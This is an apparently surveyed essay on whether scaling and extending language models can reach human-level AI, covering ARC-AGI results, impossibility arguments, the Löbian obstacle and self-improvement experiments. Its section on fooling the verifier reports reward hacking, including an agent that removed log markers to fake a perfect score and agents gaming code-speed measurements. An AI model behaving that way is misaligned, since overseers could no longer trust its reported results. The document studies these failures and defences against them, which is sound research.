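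Systems with no general ability can do well too. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles, that also scored 17% on version 2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), used no neural network and scored 13% on the public tasks of version 2, for a small fraction of a cent per task. Combining their program with the winning neural network from 2025 raised the score to 31.5%, which gives Marcus's position some support.

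### Games without instructions

The foundation replaced puzzles with games in version 3, which it released in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and can press a few keys or click a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers gave the hidden games different mechanics from the public ones so that practice would help less.

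If people need $h$ moves to finish a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI scores roughly $(h/a)^2$ on that level, so taking twice as many moves as people scores 25% and taking five times as many scores 4%. Later levels count for more.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of about ten testers finished each one. The human baseline for a level is the median number of moves among people who completed it, so those who gave up don't affect it. An average person would therefore score below 100%, and a system that matches the baseline on every level is better at these games than the average person.

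At launch, the best model scored 0.5%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto tracked the early improvement and called the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scandalously bad and scandalously good. His extrapolation would have looked reckless to most people at the time, but two months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored far above it.

 Alberto had noted that extending the trend would bring scores close to 100% by the end of 2026.

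| Model | Score in the standard set-up | Score with the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at the March 2026 launch) | 0.5% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own figure) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

### One model, two scores

Astra's two scores come from the same hidden games. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes down and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The second set-up keeps that reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, across all levels of reasoning effort, Astra scored at least 96.7% in the second set-up and at most 62.7% in the standard one.

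The standard set-up is better for comparing models because they all play under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. OpenAI's 38.3% for the older model may not come from the same games as the 7.8%. It is nearly five times as high, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports only a tripling.

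The second set-up seems fairer to me for comparing Astra with people, because a person who forgot everything after each move except a page of notes would also play badly. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts features like those in this set-up if they are available to every customer and nobody built them for the benchmark. With them, Astra at its highest effort needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

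That result counts against Chollet's objection in particular. Before the launch, his foundation expected efficiency in moves to keep separating people from AI, and it now says that this no longer separates people from Astra on this benchmark. The foundation still does not call Astra AGI, because the games are small, have fixed rules and always have a definite goal. The games are also short, with a median human attempt of 7.4 minutes, so the result is weak evidence about learning a job over six months.

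Astra is less efficient when measured by cost. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. Astra's cost per game was about 27 times the human cost, well above the fivefold limit in the forecasters' stricter standard.

### Extension or addition?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and major investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend). That sounds like an extension of existing methods, though the source is a product announcement, not a description of how the developers trained the model. The memory features are a modest addition, since they work with an existing model.

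Growth in computing power alone probably doesn't explain why scores rose so fast. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it only about triples in six months, while the best standard score went from 0.5% to 62.7%. The squared scoring exaggerates the change somewhat. ARC Prize also observes that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so models may have passed a threshold.

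Practice on similar games is another possible explanation, at least for Opus 5, which Anthropic finished after the format became public. The Decoder compares its ARC result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Its improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, where it only tied with two other models. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Opus 5's uneven results also resemble those of Sutskever's first student.

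Step-by-step reasoning, the change that mattered most on version 1, is harder to classify. It began in 2022 as a way of prompting existing models, and OpenAI later trained models to do it. It was wrong to expect either that larger models would solve these puzzles without it or that language models would never solve them.

Defenders of extension find this history encouraging. If a system lacks memory, developers can give it notes, and if it lacks exact rules, it can write code. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra built a route-finder, added combat rules and a model of the patrols, and wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. Perhaps developers can add lasting memory or a model of the physical world in the same way.

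Critics can answer that this makes the claim unfalsifiable. Suppose the first human-level system consists of a world model, a symbolic planner and a new learning algorithm, with a language model attached to read its instructions. Calling that system an extended language model would be like calling a car an extended horse-drawn cart because both have wheels and seats. Dreyfus similarly objected to counting every improvement as progress along a continuum.

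A critic who names a new missing ingredient whenever AI acquires the last one can't be proved wrong either. Chollet's criterion for AGI leaves room for this, because it is met only when nobody can any longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The criterion is still a sensible basis for a series of benchmarks, and his foundation is already planning the next one.

### Where to draw the line

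One way to tell an extension from a new paradigm is to remove the old part and see what still works. A car runs without the horse, so it is a new kind of vehicle. Astra's code-running software does nothing without the language model, so adding the software was an extension. A change is an extension if the system's performance still depends mostly on the pretrained model, and a new paradigm if the system would do nearly as well without it.

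It also matters whether any technique that has to be added already exists. Developers can improve a technique that works, and past trends give some idea of how quickly. But we can't use growth in computing power to predict when someone will invent a new one, even if it would be easy to add to today's models.

| Change | Does the pretrained model still do most of the work? | Does a working version exist? |
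|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning before answering | Yes | Yes |
| Retained reasoning, notes and code | Yes | Yes |
| Learning a job over months | It depends on the method | Not at the level of a good employee |
| JEPA as the core of a system | No | In research, but not at human level |

By this test, the known gains on ARC-AGI by leading language models were extensions, including those that needed a new technique. It is not yet clear whether extensions will also be enough for learning on the job. Both sides could make the dispute testable by agreeing now on a six-month trial of that ability and repeating it as models grow. Suppose effective compute rises another thousandfold, which would take about three years at a tenfold annual rate, and developers add whatever memory software they like. If scores on the trial stayed flat while other scores kept rising,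 that would be good evidence that today's methods lack something. If the trial scores approached those of new employees, that would answer Patel's objection.

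## Is there a proof that human-level AI cannot be built this way?

Several philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists have offered proofs that human-level AI is impossible. A correct proof would settle the question for good, whereas a six-month trial can show only how one system performs, and developers can always repeat it with a better one. The mathematics behind these proofs is mostly uncontroversial, but people disagree about whether it applies to human minds and to the systems being built.

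### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, covers basic arithmetic and could be listed by a machine, then some true statements can't be proved from it. For any such system $F$, he constructed a sentence $G$ that amounts to "$F$ does not prove this sentence". If $F$ is consistent, it can't prove $G$, so $G$ is true.

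The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A computer that does mathematics is equivalent to some formal system $F$.
2. $F$ cannot prove its own sentence $G$.
3. A human mathematician can see that $G$ is true.
4. So the mathematician is not equivalent to any such computer.

The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and suggested that the brain uses undiscovered physics that no ordinary computer can simulate.

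Critics mostly reject the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true, and $F$ can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that $G$ is true, the mathematician has to know that $F$ is consistent. This is reasonable for ordinary arithmetic, but a system that captured everything a mathematician could come to believe would be very complicated, and mathematicians make mistakes. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on logical axioms that he trusted, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

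In Penrose's later version, the mathematician supposes that she is $F$ and reasons from her knowledge that her own thinking is sound. She reaches a contradiction, and Penrose concludes that she is not $F$. In 1995 Chalmers answered that assuming she knows her thinking is sound leads to a contradiction by itself, so the contradiction can't show whether her brain works like a computer.

If Lucas were right, no program on an ordinary computer, including a language model or a brain emulation, could fully match a human mathematician. Human-level AI that matches an average person might still be possible, because most people's jobs never require them to judge a Gödel sentence.

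### Bringsjord's classes of machine

In the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper, Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation, which sorts machines by the problems they can solve, however long they take. Ordinary computers are at the Turing level. A hypothetical super-Turing machine could solve more problems, such as telling for every program whether it will ever stop.

Bringsjord's main argument is that a Turing-level system can never create a super-Turing one, so a series of machines that starts with ordinary AI will never reach AI++, Chalmers's label for AI far beyond any human. His secondary argument is that humans are super-Turing and AI is confined to the Turing level, so AI can never reach human level.

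In reply to the main argument, Chalmers says that a machine's class is a poor guide to its intelligence. If humans are at the Turing level, then mice, apes and Einstein are all in the same class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of it. Chalmers also says that the theory limits only what a machine can create with its own internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains super-Turing processes, an ordinary AI might direct equipment to build a machine that exploits them.

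In reply to the secondary argument, Chalmers says there is little reason to think that humans are super-Turing. Bringsjord has elsewhere defended the idea with arguments from Gödel, which Chalmers thinks fail. Human experience doesn't suggest it either. For example, a simple program can check the even numbers above 2 one by one and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians worked for more than two centuries without finding out whether it would ever stop.

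Chalmers's remaining reply is that if humans are natural systems with super-Turing abilities, engineers could perhaps build the same processes into an artificial system. This would defend the possibility of human-level AI, but not the claim that people can reach it by extending existing systems, which run on ordinary chips. That claim is true only if human cognitive work doesn't require super-Turing abilities, even if humans have them.

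### Learning to behave like a person

Lucas denied that human thinking is a form of computation. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant for the sake of argument that it is, so a program that behaves like a person must exist. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to prove that nobody can find such a program by learning from examples in a realistic amount of time.

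They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw samples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations paired with what people do in them. The data contain no errors, and she may use any method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each situation $s$ is a string of $n$ binary digits. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set that people might show in situation $s$. She has to find a program $A$, no longer than some fixed limit, for which

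$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

The fraction is what she would score by choosing behaviours at random. If 5 of 1,000 possible behaviours are humanlike, random choice succeeds 0.5% of the time, and her program only has to do slightly better. She doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt. Her chance of finding one and the margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as situations become more complex, as long as they shrink no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$.

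Even so, van Rooij and colleagues argue that the problem is *intractable*, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of $n$. They assume, as most computer scientists do, that certain hard problems have no fast solution. The difference is enormous for large $n$. With $n = 300$, a method that takes $n^3$ steps needs 27 million, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

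The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. You receive pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a string of digits and $y$ is a single digit. The task is to decide whether some short, fast program predicts $y$ from $x$ perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

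1. Give her method the pairs, treating each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as the behaviour.
2. Run it many times, test each resulting program on new pairs, and keep the best one.
3. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, because the promise excludes anything in between. If it doesn't, a perfect program almost certainly doesn't exist.

All of this would be fast, which would contradict Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist. They also conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human only until somebody tests it rigorously.

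### Whose behaviour is it?

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the first step of that procedure is a mistake. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any process that a computer can sample quickly, and they need not resemble anything a person would do. Her method might learn human behaviour well and fail on those pairs, in which case it wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

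The appendix to the original proof avoids this gap by requiring the method to learn regardless of the distribution. But then the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It does not rule out a fast method that learns the patterns needed for human-level AI.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks that machines can learn. If we replace human behaviour with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, the same steps "prove" that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, which a neural network learned to do in 2012. The steps would also rule out learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

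A defender could answer that human behaviour is close to arbitrary, because a person with pen and paper can follow almost any algorithm. For instance, people can encrypt messages with a secret key, and no feasible method could learn to predict the results from examples. But another person couldn't predict them either, so failing at this doesn't put a machine below human level. If the machine has the key and the encryption program, it can run the program.

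To repair the proof, someone would have to define humanlike behaviour mathematically and show that even learning methods well suited to it are too slow. Guerzhoy thinks both tasks face fundamental barriers, though he doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

Language models suggest that at least some of it is. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat chance by a small margin. By the 2022 scaling formula, the Chinchilla model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 14%, while chance is below 0.01% with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that machines may succeed in trivially simple situations, but continuing a page of ordinary prose is not trivial.

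The exchange hasn't gone much further. Guerzhoy's objection has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the theorem. A later paper by van Rooij and Guest, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, restates the theorem and adds that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI, but it doesn't mention Guerzhoy.

Evolution produced human-level intelligence. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that if this task is intractable, either the Earth was exponentially lucky or the famous hard problems have fast solutions. But evolution may have solved an easier problem, since it never had to copy an existing mind from samples of its behaviour.

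That also limits what a repaired proof could rule out. Dr. Ingenia may use any method, but her only information is what people do. The theorem wouldn't cover a brain emulation made from a detailed scan, or a system that works as well as people without behaving like them. Chess programs, for example, win with moves that few humans would choose.

### Minds as complex systems

A much broader claim comes from Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, who defend the thesis of their 2022 book that AGI is mathematically impossible. They are materialists, so they don't rely on anything non-physical in the mind. Their argument is roughly this:

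1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

A complex system, in their sense, keeps evolving, depends on its context and has no stable set of possible states. They support the second premise with the idea of ergodicity. A process is *ergodic* if one long run has the same average as many separate runs at a single moment. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies your wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all gamblers grows by 5% a round, but a single gambler who keeps playing typically loses about 5% a round, because $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$.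 If everyone starts with \$100, after 100 rounds the average is about \$13,150, while the typical gambler has 52 cents.

Machine learning has a related weakness, because good results in training guarantee good results on new data only if they come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this is never true of data from human life, so no training set, however large, can represent human life adequately.

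A system may still succeed without a guarantee. People also learn from a past that differs from the future. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. That describes what a machine would have to do, but it doesn't show that no machine can do it.

The gamble is also an awkward example for them, because a line of arithmetic describes it completely even though it is non-ergodic. They grant that it doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regular patterns. But then their argument depends on that lack of regularity rather than on non-ergodicity, and much of human language and behaviour is regular enough for people to learn it from one another.

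The usual reply is that learning systems don't need a model of the mind. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, says the book assumes that human-level technology requires a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system, and he sees no reason to accept that assumption. Developers built today's language models without writing equations for how people think.

Landgrebe and Smith count the trained network as a huge implicit model, so in their view the same limits apply to it. This is a fair answer to the claim that no model is involved, but it leaves open how accurate the model has to be. People can converse without predicting each other's sentences, and human drivers have accidents. Rapaport argues that an AGI only has to get within the wide range of human ability and need not reproduce anybody's brain perfectly.

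Some people try to prove the opposite, that human-level AI must be possible. One argument is that the brain is a physical system and that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the simulation would need the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. Another argument relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith correctly point out that this shows only that a suitable network exists, and training may never find it.

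These are good replies, but they suggest that "mathematically impossible" is too strong. The authors say that it could be possible in principle to simulate a brain despite the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. Rapaport had already objected that they had shown only that human-level AI is impossible in practice, and only with the kinds of mathematics now in use.

Landgrebe and Smith also attack the evidence from benchmarks. They cite an OpenAI audit that found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 difficult problems from a popular programming test. They accept that a bad test can't prove that machines lack the ability, but they predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests whose material was absent from their training. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games counts against this prediction, though these games have fixed rules, which real-life situations often lack.

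If the argument worked, it would rule out human-level AI on any computer, whether built through machine learning, brain emulation or handwritten programs.

### Can a system prove that its successor is safe?

Amplification faces a limit of its own, which would remain even if people had already built human-level AI. Imagine a cautious AI that acts only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms $T$, that the action is safe. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 why it can't approve the plan:

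1. The AI has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. It can't check every action in advance, because the successor is supposed to think of actions that it can't.
3. It does know that the successor will act only after proving from $T$ that the action is safe.
4. So it has to prove, using $T$, that any action $T$ proves safe really is safe.

The last step runs into a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, which is why the problem is called the Löbian obstacle. Write $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$". Löb's theorem says that

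$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P.$$

In other words, $T$ can prove that its own proofs of a statement are trustworthy only if it can already prove the statement. Let $P$ be "cutting off the hospital's electricity is safe". If the AI could complete step 4, $T$ would prove that this action and every other action is safe, so its proofs of safety would be worthless.

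The reason is a sentence $L$ that means "if $T$ proves $L$, then $P$". Suppose $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$.

1. If $T$ proved $L$, it could also prove that it had done so, because checking a proof is mechanical. Putting the two together, it would prove $P$.
2. $T$ can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box L \rightarrow \Box P$.
3. Combined with the supposition, this gives $\Box L \rightarrow P$, which is what $L$ says. So $T$ proves $L$.
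4. By step 1, $T$ also proves $P$.

The same limit explains what goes wrong for Penrose's mathematician when she assumes that her own thinking is sound.

The AI could approve a successor with weaker axioms if its own axioms are those of the weaker system plus the statement that the weaker system is sound. But that successor could only trust one with still weaker axioms. If the original AI started with ten such layers, the eleventh generation could not approve any successor.

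None of this prevents an AI from building a better AI, unless it must first have a general proof that an equally strong successor is safe. Designs that rely on proof, such as the Gödel machine, have to deal with this problem. Developers of language models instead test a new version and keep it if the results are good enough. They don't try to prove that its reasoning is sound, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

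Testing gives up certainty in exchange. If a new system completes 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without a serious mistake, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 0.3%, and only for tasks like those in the test. Small risks also accumulate over many generations. If each of 49 generations has an independent 1% chance of introducing a dangerous flaw that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such flaw is

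$$1 - 0.99^{49} \approx 39\%.$$

Later tests may catch the flaw, unless the flawed system helped to write them.

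## What have self-improving systems achieved in experiments?

People who build self-improving systems have mostly given up on proof and rely on tests. Nearly all of their systems run the same loop:

1. Propose a change.
2. Run the changed version on some tasks.
3. Score the results with a verifier.
4. Keep the change if the score is good enough, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat, starting from a version the loop has kept.

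In self-improving systems, a language model now usually proposes changes to the system, and a verifier scores them. The verifier matters at least as much as the model, because a change that wrongly gets a high score becomes part of the next version.

A self-improving system may change its training data, its parameters (often called weights), the agent software around the model, or the training infrastructure (the programs and chips that training runs on). New agent software takes little compute to test, but it doesn't make the underlying model more capable. New data or parameters can improve the model itself, but this requires a training run. Better infrastructure makes every later run cheaper but doesn't directly improve the model.

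### Early attempts

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, built around 1980, was a collection of rules of thumb, some of which wrote and revised other rules. It helped Lenat design fleets that won a national war-game tournament two years running, though he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win. Lenat also found that one of its new rules had quickly earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable.

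Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, first described in 2003, would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how developers trained its underlying model.

In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published the Self-Taught Optimizer, a short program that used a language model to improve other programs. They then had the program improve itself. Later versions got better at improving programs with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. This fits the idea that a system needs a minimum level of ability before it can start improving itself.

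### Five recent systems

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with programming tests. It began with a deliberately simple agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and edit files. In each round, an agent from an archive of earlier versions reads the logs of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. Any new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one.

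After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. When the original agent did all the editing, progress levelled off early. The improved code also worked with a model it wasn't developed for, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 59.5%. But human developers already knew some of the new features, such as making several attempts and picking the best.

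Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) improves programs other than its own. Gemini models propose edits, and an automatic verifier scores each version. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best general method, dating from 1969, had needed 49. Genewein and colleagues also mention that it improved the circuits of a production chip. AlphaEvolve sped up one operation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. This is a case of AI helping to build its successor, but halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of that size.

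*SEAL* (2025), from a group at MIT, changes a model's parameters. The model reads a passage, writes its own study notes and trains on them, then answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards the notes that most improve its answers. A model with 7 billion parameters answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passages alone, and 39.7% after also training on notes it wrote before any reinforcement learning. Two rounds of reinforcement learning raised this to 47%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When the model studied one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

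*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes *AIDE²*, a system that the company Weco announced in July 2026. An inner agent improves code for AI research tasks on a fixed budget, and an outer agent rewrites the inner one. The inner agent sees a public score, but the system uses private data that the inner agent never sees to choose which rewrites to keep. Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven, which raised the inner agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749.

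About 60% of that gain was therefore catching up with human engineers. The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks not used in selection, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. These results are better evidence of improvement than the rising score on the selection tasks, because a loop that keeps the highest-scoring agent will sometimes keep one that scored well by luck.

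Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate how often this would happen if no proposal were any better than the original and luck affected each score independently. The $i$th score would be the highest so far with probability $1/i$, so with the original and 99 proposals, the expected number of rewrites kept is

$$\sum_{i=2}^{100} \frac{1}{i} \approx 4.2.$$

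AIDE²'s main run kept seven rewrites, and its two other complete runs kept two and four, an average of 4.3. These counts are no evidence that the gains were real, but they don't show that the gains were luck either, because real scores aren't fully independent.

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) from Amazon used coding agents to train a separate model with 30 billion parameters. The experiment ran for four rounds over several weeks. In each round, eight agents worked in parallel. One repeated the baseline to measure noise, and the others tried different changes to the data or training method. The model's score in a public reasoning contest rose from 0.80 to 0.86, which put it eighth among about 4,000 entries. The top human entry scored 0.87.

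An earlier version, in which specialised agents built on each other's unfinished work, had failed because unnoticed errors accumulated. The final version therefore started each round from the same human-checked workspace. It carried forward settings and advice about what to try, but no trained models.

| System | What the loop changed | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | The language model and the rule for choosing which agent to modify |
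| AlphaEvolve | Other programs, including training infrastructure | Its own search procedure |
| SEAL | Training data and, through it, the model's parameters | The learning algorithm |
| AIDE² | The inner agent's code | Both language models and the outer agent |
| A-Evolve-Training | A separate model's data and training method | The starting workspace and the basic rules of the search |

Only SEAL trained the model that was making the proposals, and that was a small model.

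### Is the new version better at improving things?

None of these scores shows that improving a system makes it better at making further improvements, because a fixed procedure can also keep producing better systems for a while. The decisive test is to give the improved system and its predecessor the same starting point and resources, let each make the next improvements, and compare the results. Chen and her colleagues call this a swap test.

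The gains within a single run don't reliably show whether the improver is getting better. If a later improver achieves a larger gain than an earlier one, it may be better, or it may have been working on a system that was easier to improve. Gains can also shrink near the top of a benchmark even as the improver gets better.

Few researchers compare an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points on equal budgets, partly because of the cost. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies, of which 26 claimed to have produced a better improvement procedure. Only four of those 26 made this comparison.

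Srikanth and colleagues ran a version they call the ignition test. They used the best agent from the first half of AIDE²'s run as the outer agent and compared it with the human-built agent that had discovered it. Each made 50 rewrites in each of three runs. The average final grades were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The discovered agent got close to its final grade in about half as many steps, but the runs varied so much that the researchers called the result inconclusive.

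In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got a clearer result. They extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that it could also rewrite the part of the program that proposes changes. They developed this improver on two jobs, predicting whether conferences would accept papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot. They then stopped it from changing itself and gave it a new job, building a program to grade answers to olympiad mathematics problems.

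In 50 rounds, the original improver achieved a median gain of zero, while the developed one raised the grading program's score from zero to 0.63. To check that the improver was responsible, the researchers gave it the original, undeveloped grading program, and the score still rose by 0.62. The improver had therefore become better at improving something outside its own training.

That is probably the best experimental evidence so far for a recursive gain, but the original improver was very basic. The original grading program scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and fixing that accounted for part of the 0.63. When the researchers let both improvers keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, the developed one reached 0.64 and the original 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. A grader designed by people scored 0.67. Starting with the developed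 improver saved time, but there is no clear evidence that it led to a better final result.

An intelligence explosion would need gains like these to continue, and showing that they do would take a series of swap tests. The gap to human level is finite, so even a system that never gets better at making improvements could be enough to close it.

The 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, by Wu, Xu and colleagues, finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce the next ones, but that nobody has shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates. Another 2026 survey, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, similarly concludes that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

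Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a five-level classification that researchers in China proposed in September 2026. At the lower levels, people lead most of the development. At higher levels, the system increasingly finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them, and at the top level it improves how it improves itself. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which presents a system for robot skills, uses a five-level scale by Duan and colleagues that has the same top level. It claims only the first three levels for its own system.

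Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that talk of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves is nonsense. He argues that a system would also have to improve its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. This is a reasonable objection to the idea of AI improving itself without people, but it is weaker against the claim that AI can help people build human-level AI, since people can supply the chips and much of the testing.

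### Gains that level off

AIDE²'s original run ended at 0.778, and later runs with two different outer agents ended at averages of 0.780 and 0.782. These similar results suggest that something other than the outer agent limited performance, perhaps the inner agent's model, which never changed. On the four outside benchmarks, the agent from step 47 did best on two and the final agent, from step 85, did best on the other two. The second half of the run therefore did not consistently improve performance outside the tasks used for selection.

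Developers can raise such a limit by putting a stronger model inside the agent, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's result with Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed, but people had trained that model. To raise the limit itself, a self-improving system would also have to train a better model, and each test would take far longer than testing an edit to agent software.

Choosing which version to improve next is also difficult. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) judges an agent by how well all its descendants perform, because the agent with the best score isn't necessarily the one with the most potential for self-improvement.

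### Fooling the verifier

EURISKO's self-crediting rule is an early example of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. A later example comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which researchers wanted to stop agents from claiming to have run tools they had not run. The researchers used markers in the log to detect these false claims, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

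Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking by asking their agents to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips. The agents saw only how fast each piece ran by itself. The researchers then tested whether the speed-ups held up in real training programs. The original agent hacked the score in 55% of 38 cases and the final one in 32%, though nobody had selected agents for honesty. The human-built agent did so in 39%, only three more cases than the final agent. A self-improvement loop can evidently reduce reward hacking as it improves an agent, but a rate of about a third is still high.

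Hidden tests are the usual remedy, and they helped A-Evolve-Training when its internal score stopped being useful. In the third round, the agents raised that score from 0.84 to 0.93, mostly by training on the type of problem where the model looked weakest, but the contest score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. In the next round, the system allowed changes that lowered the internal score if they might raise the contest score. The internal score fell to 0.89 and the contest score rose to 0.86. That last gain is small enough to be partly noise, and the public leaderboard was no longer a truly hidden test because the system consulted it every round.

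A hidden test also fails if its grader makes the same mistakes as the verifier. Chen and her colleagues describe an experiment in which a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on hidden questions didn't change. Judges built from other models accepted some of the same wrong answers. A grader that doesn't share the fault, such as a program that checks the answer exactly, is safer.

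Another remedy is to require stronger evidence before keeping a change. Chen and colleagues report that one such method, REUSE, cut the share of changes that systems wrongly kept from as much as 20.7% to zero in its designers' experiments.

### Training on a model's own output

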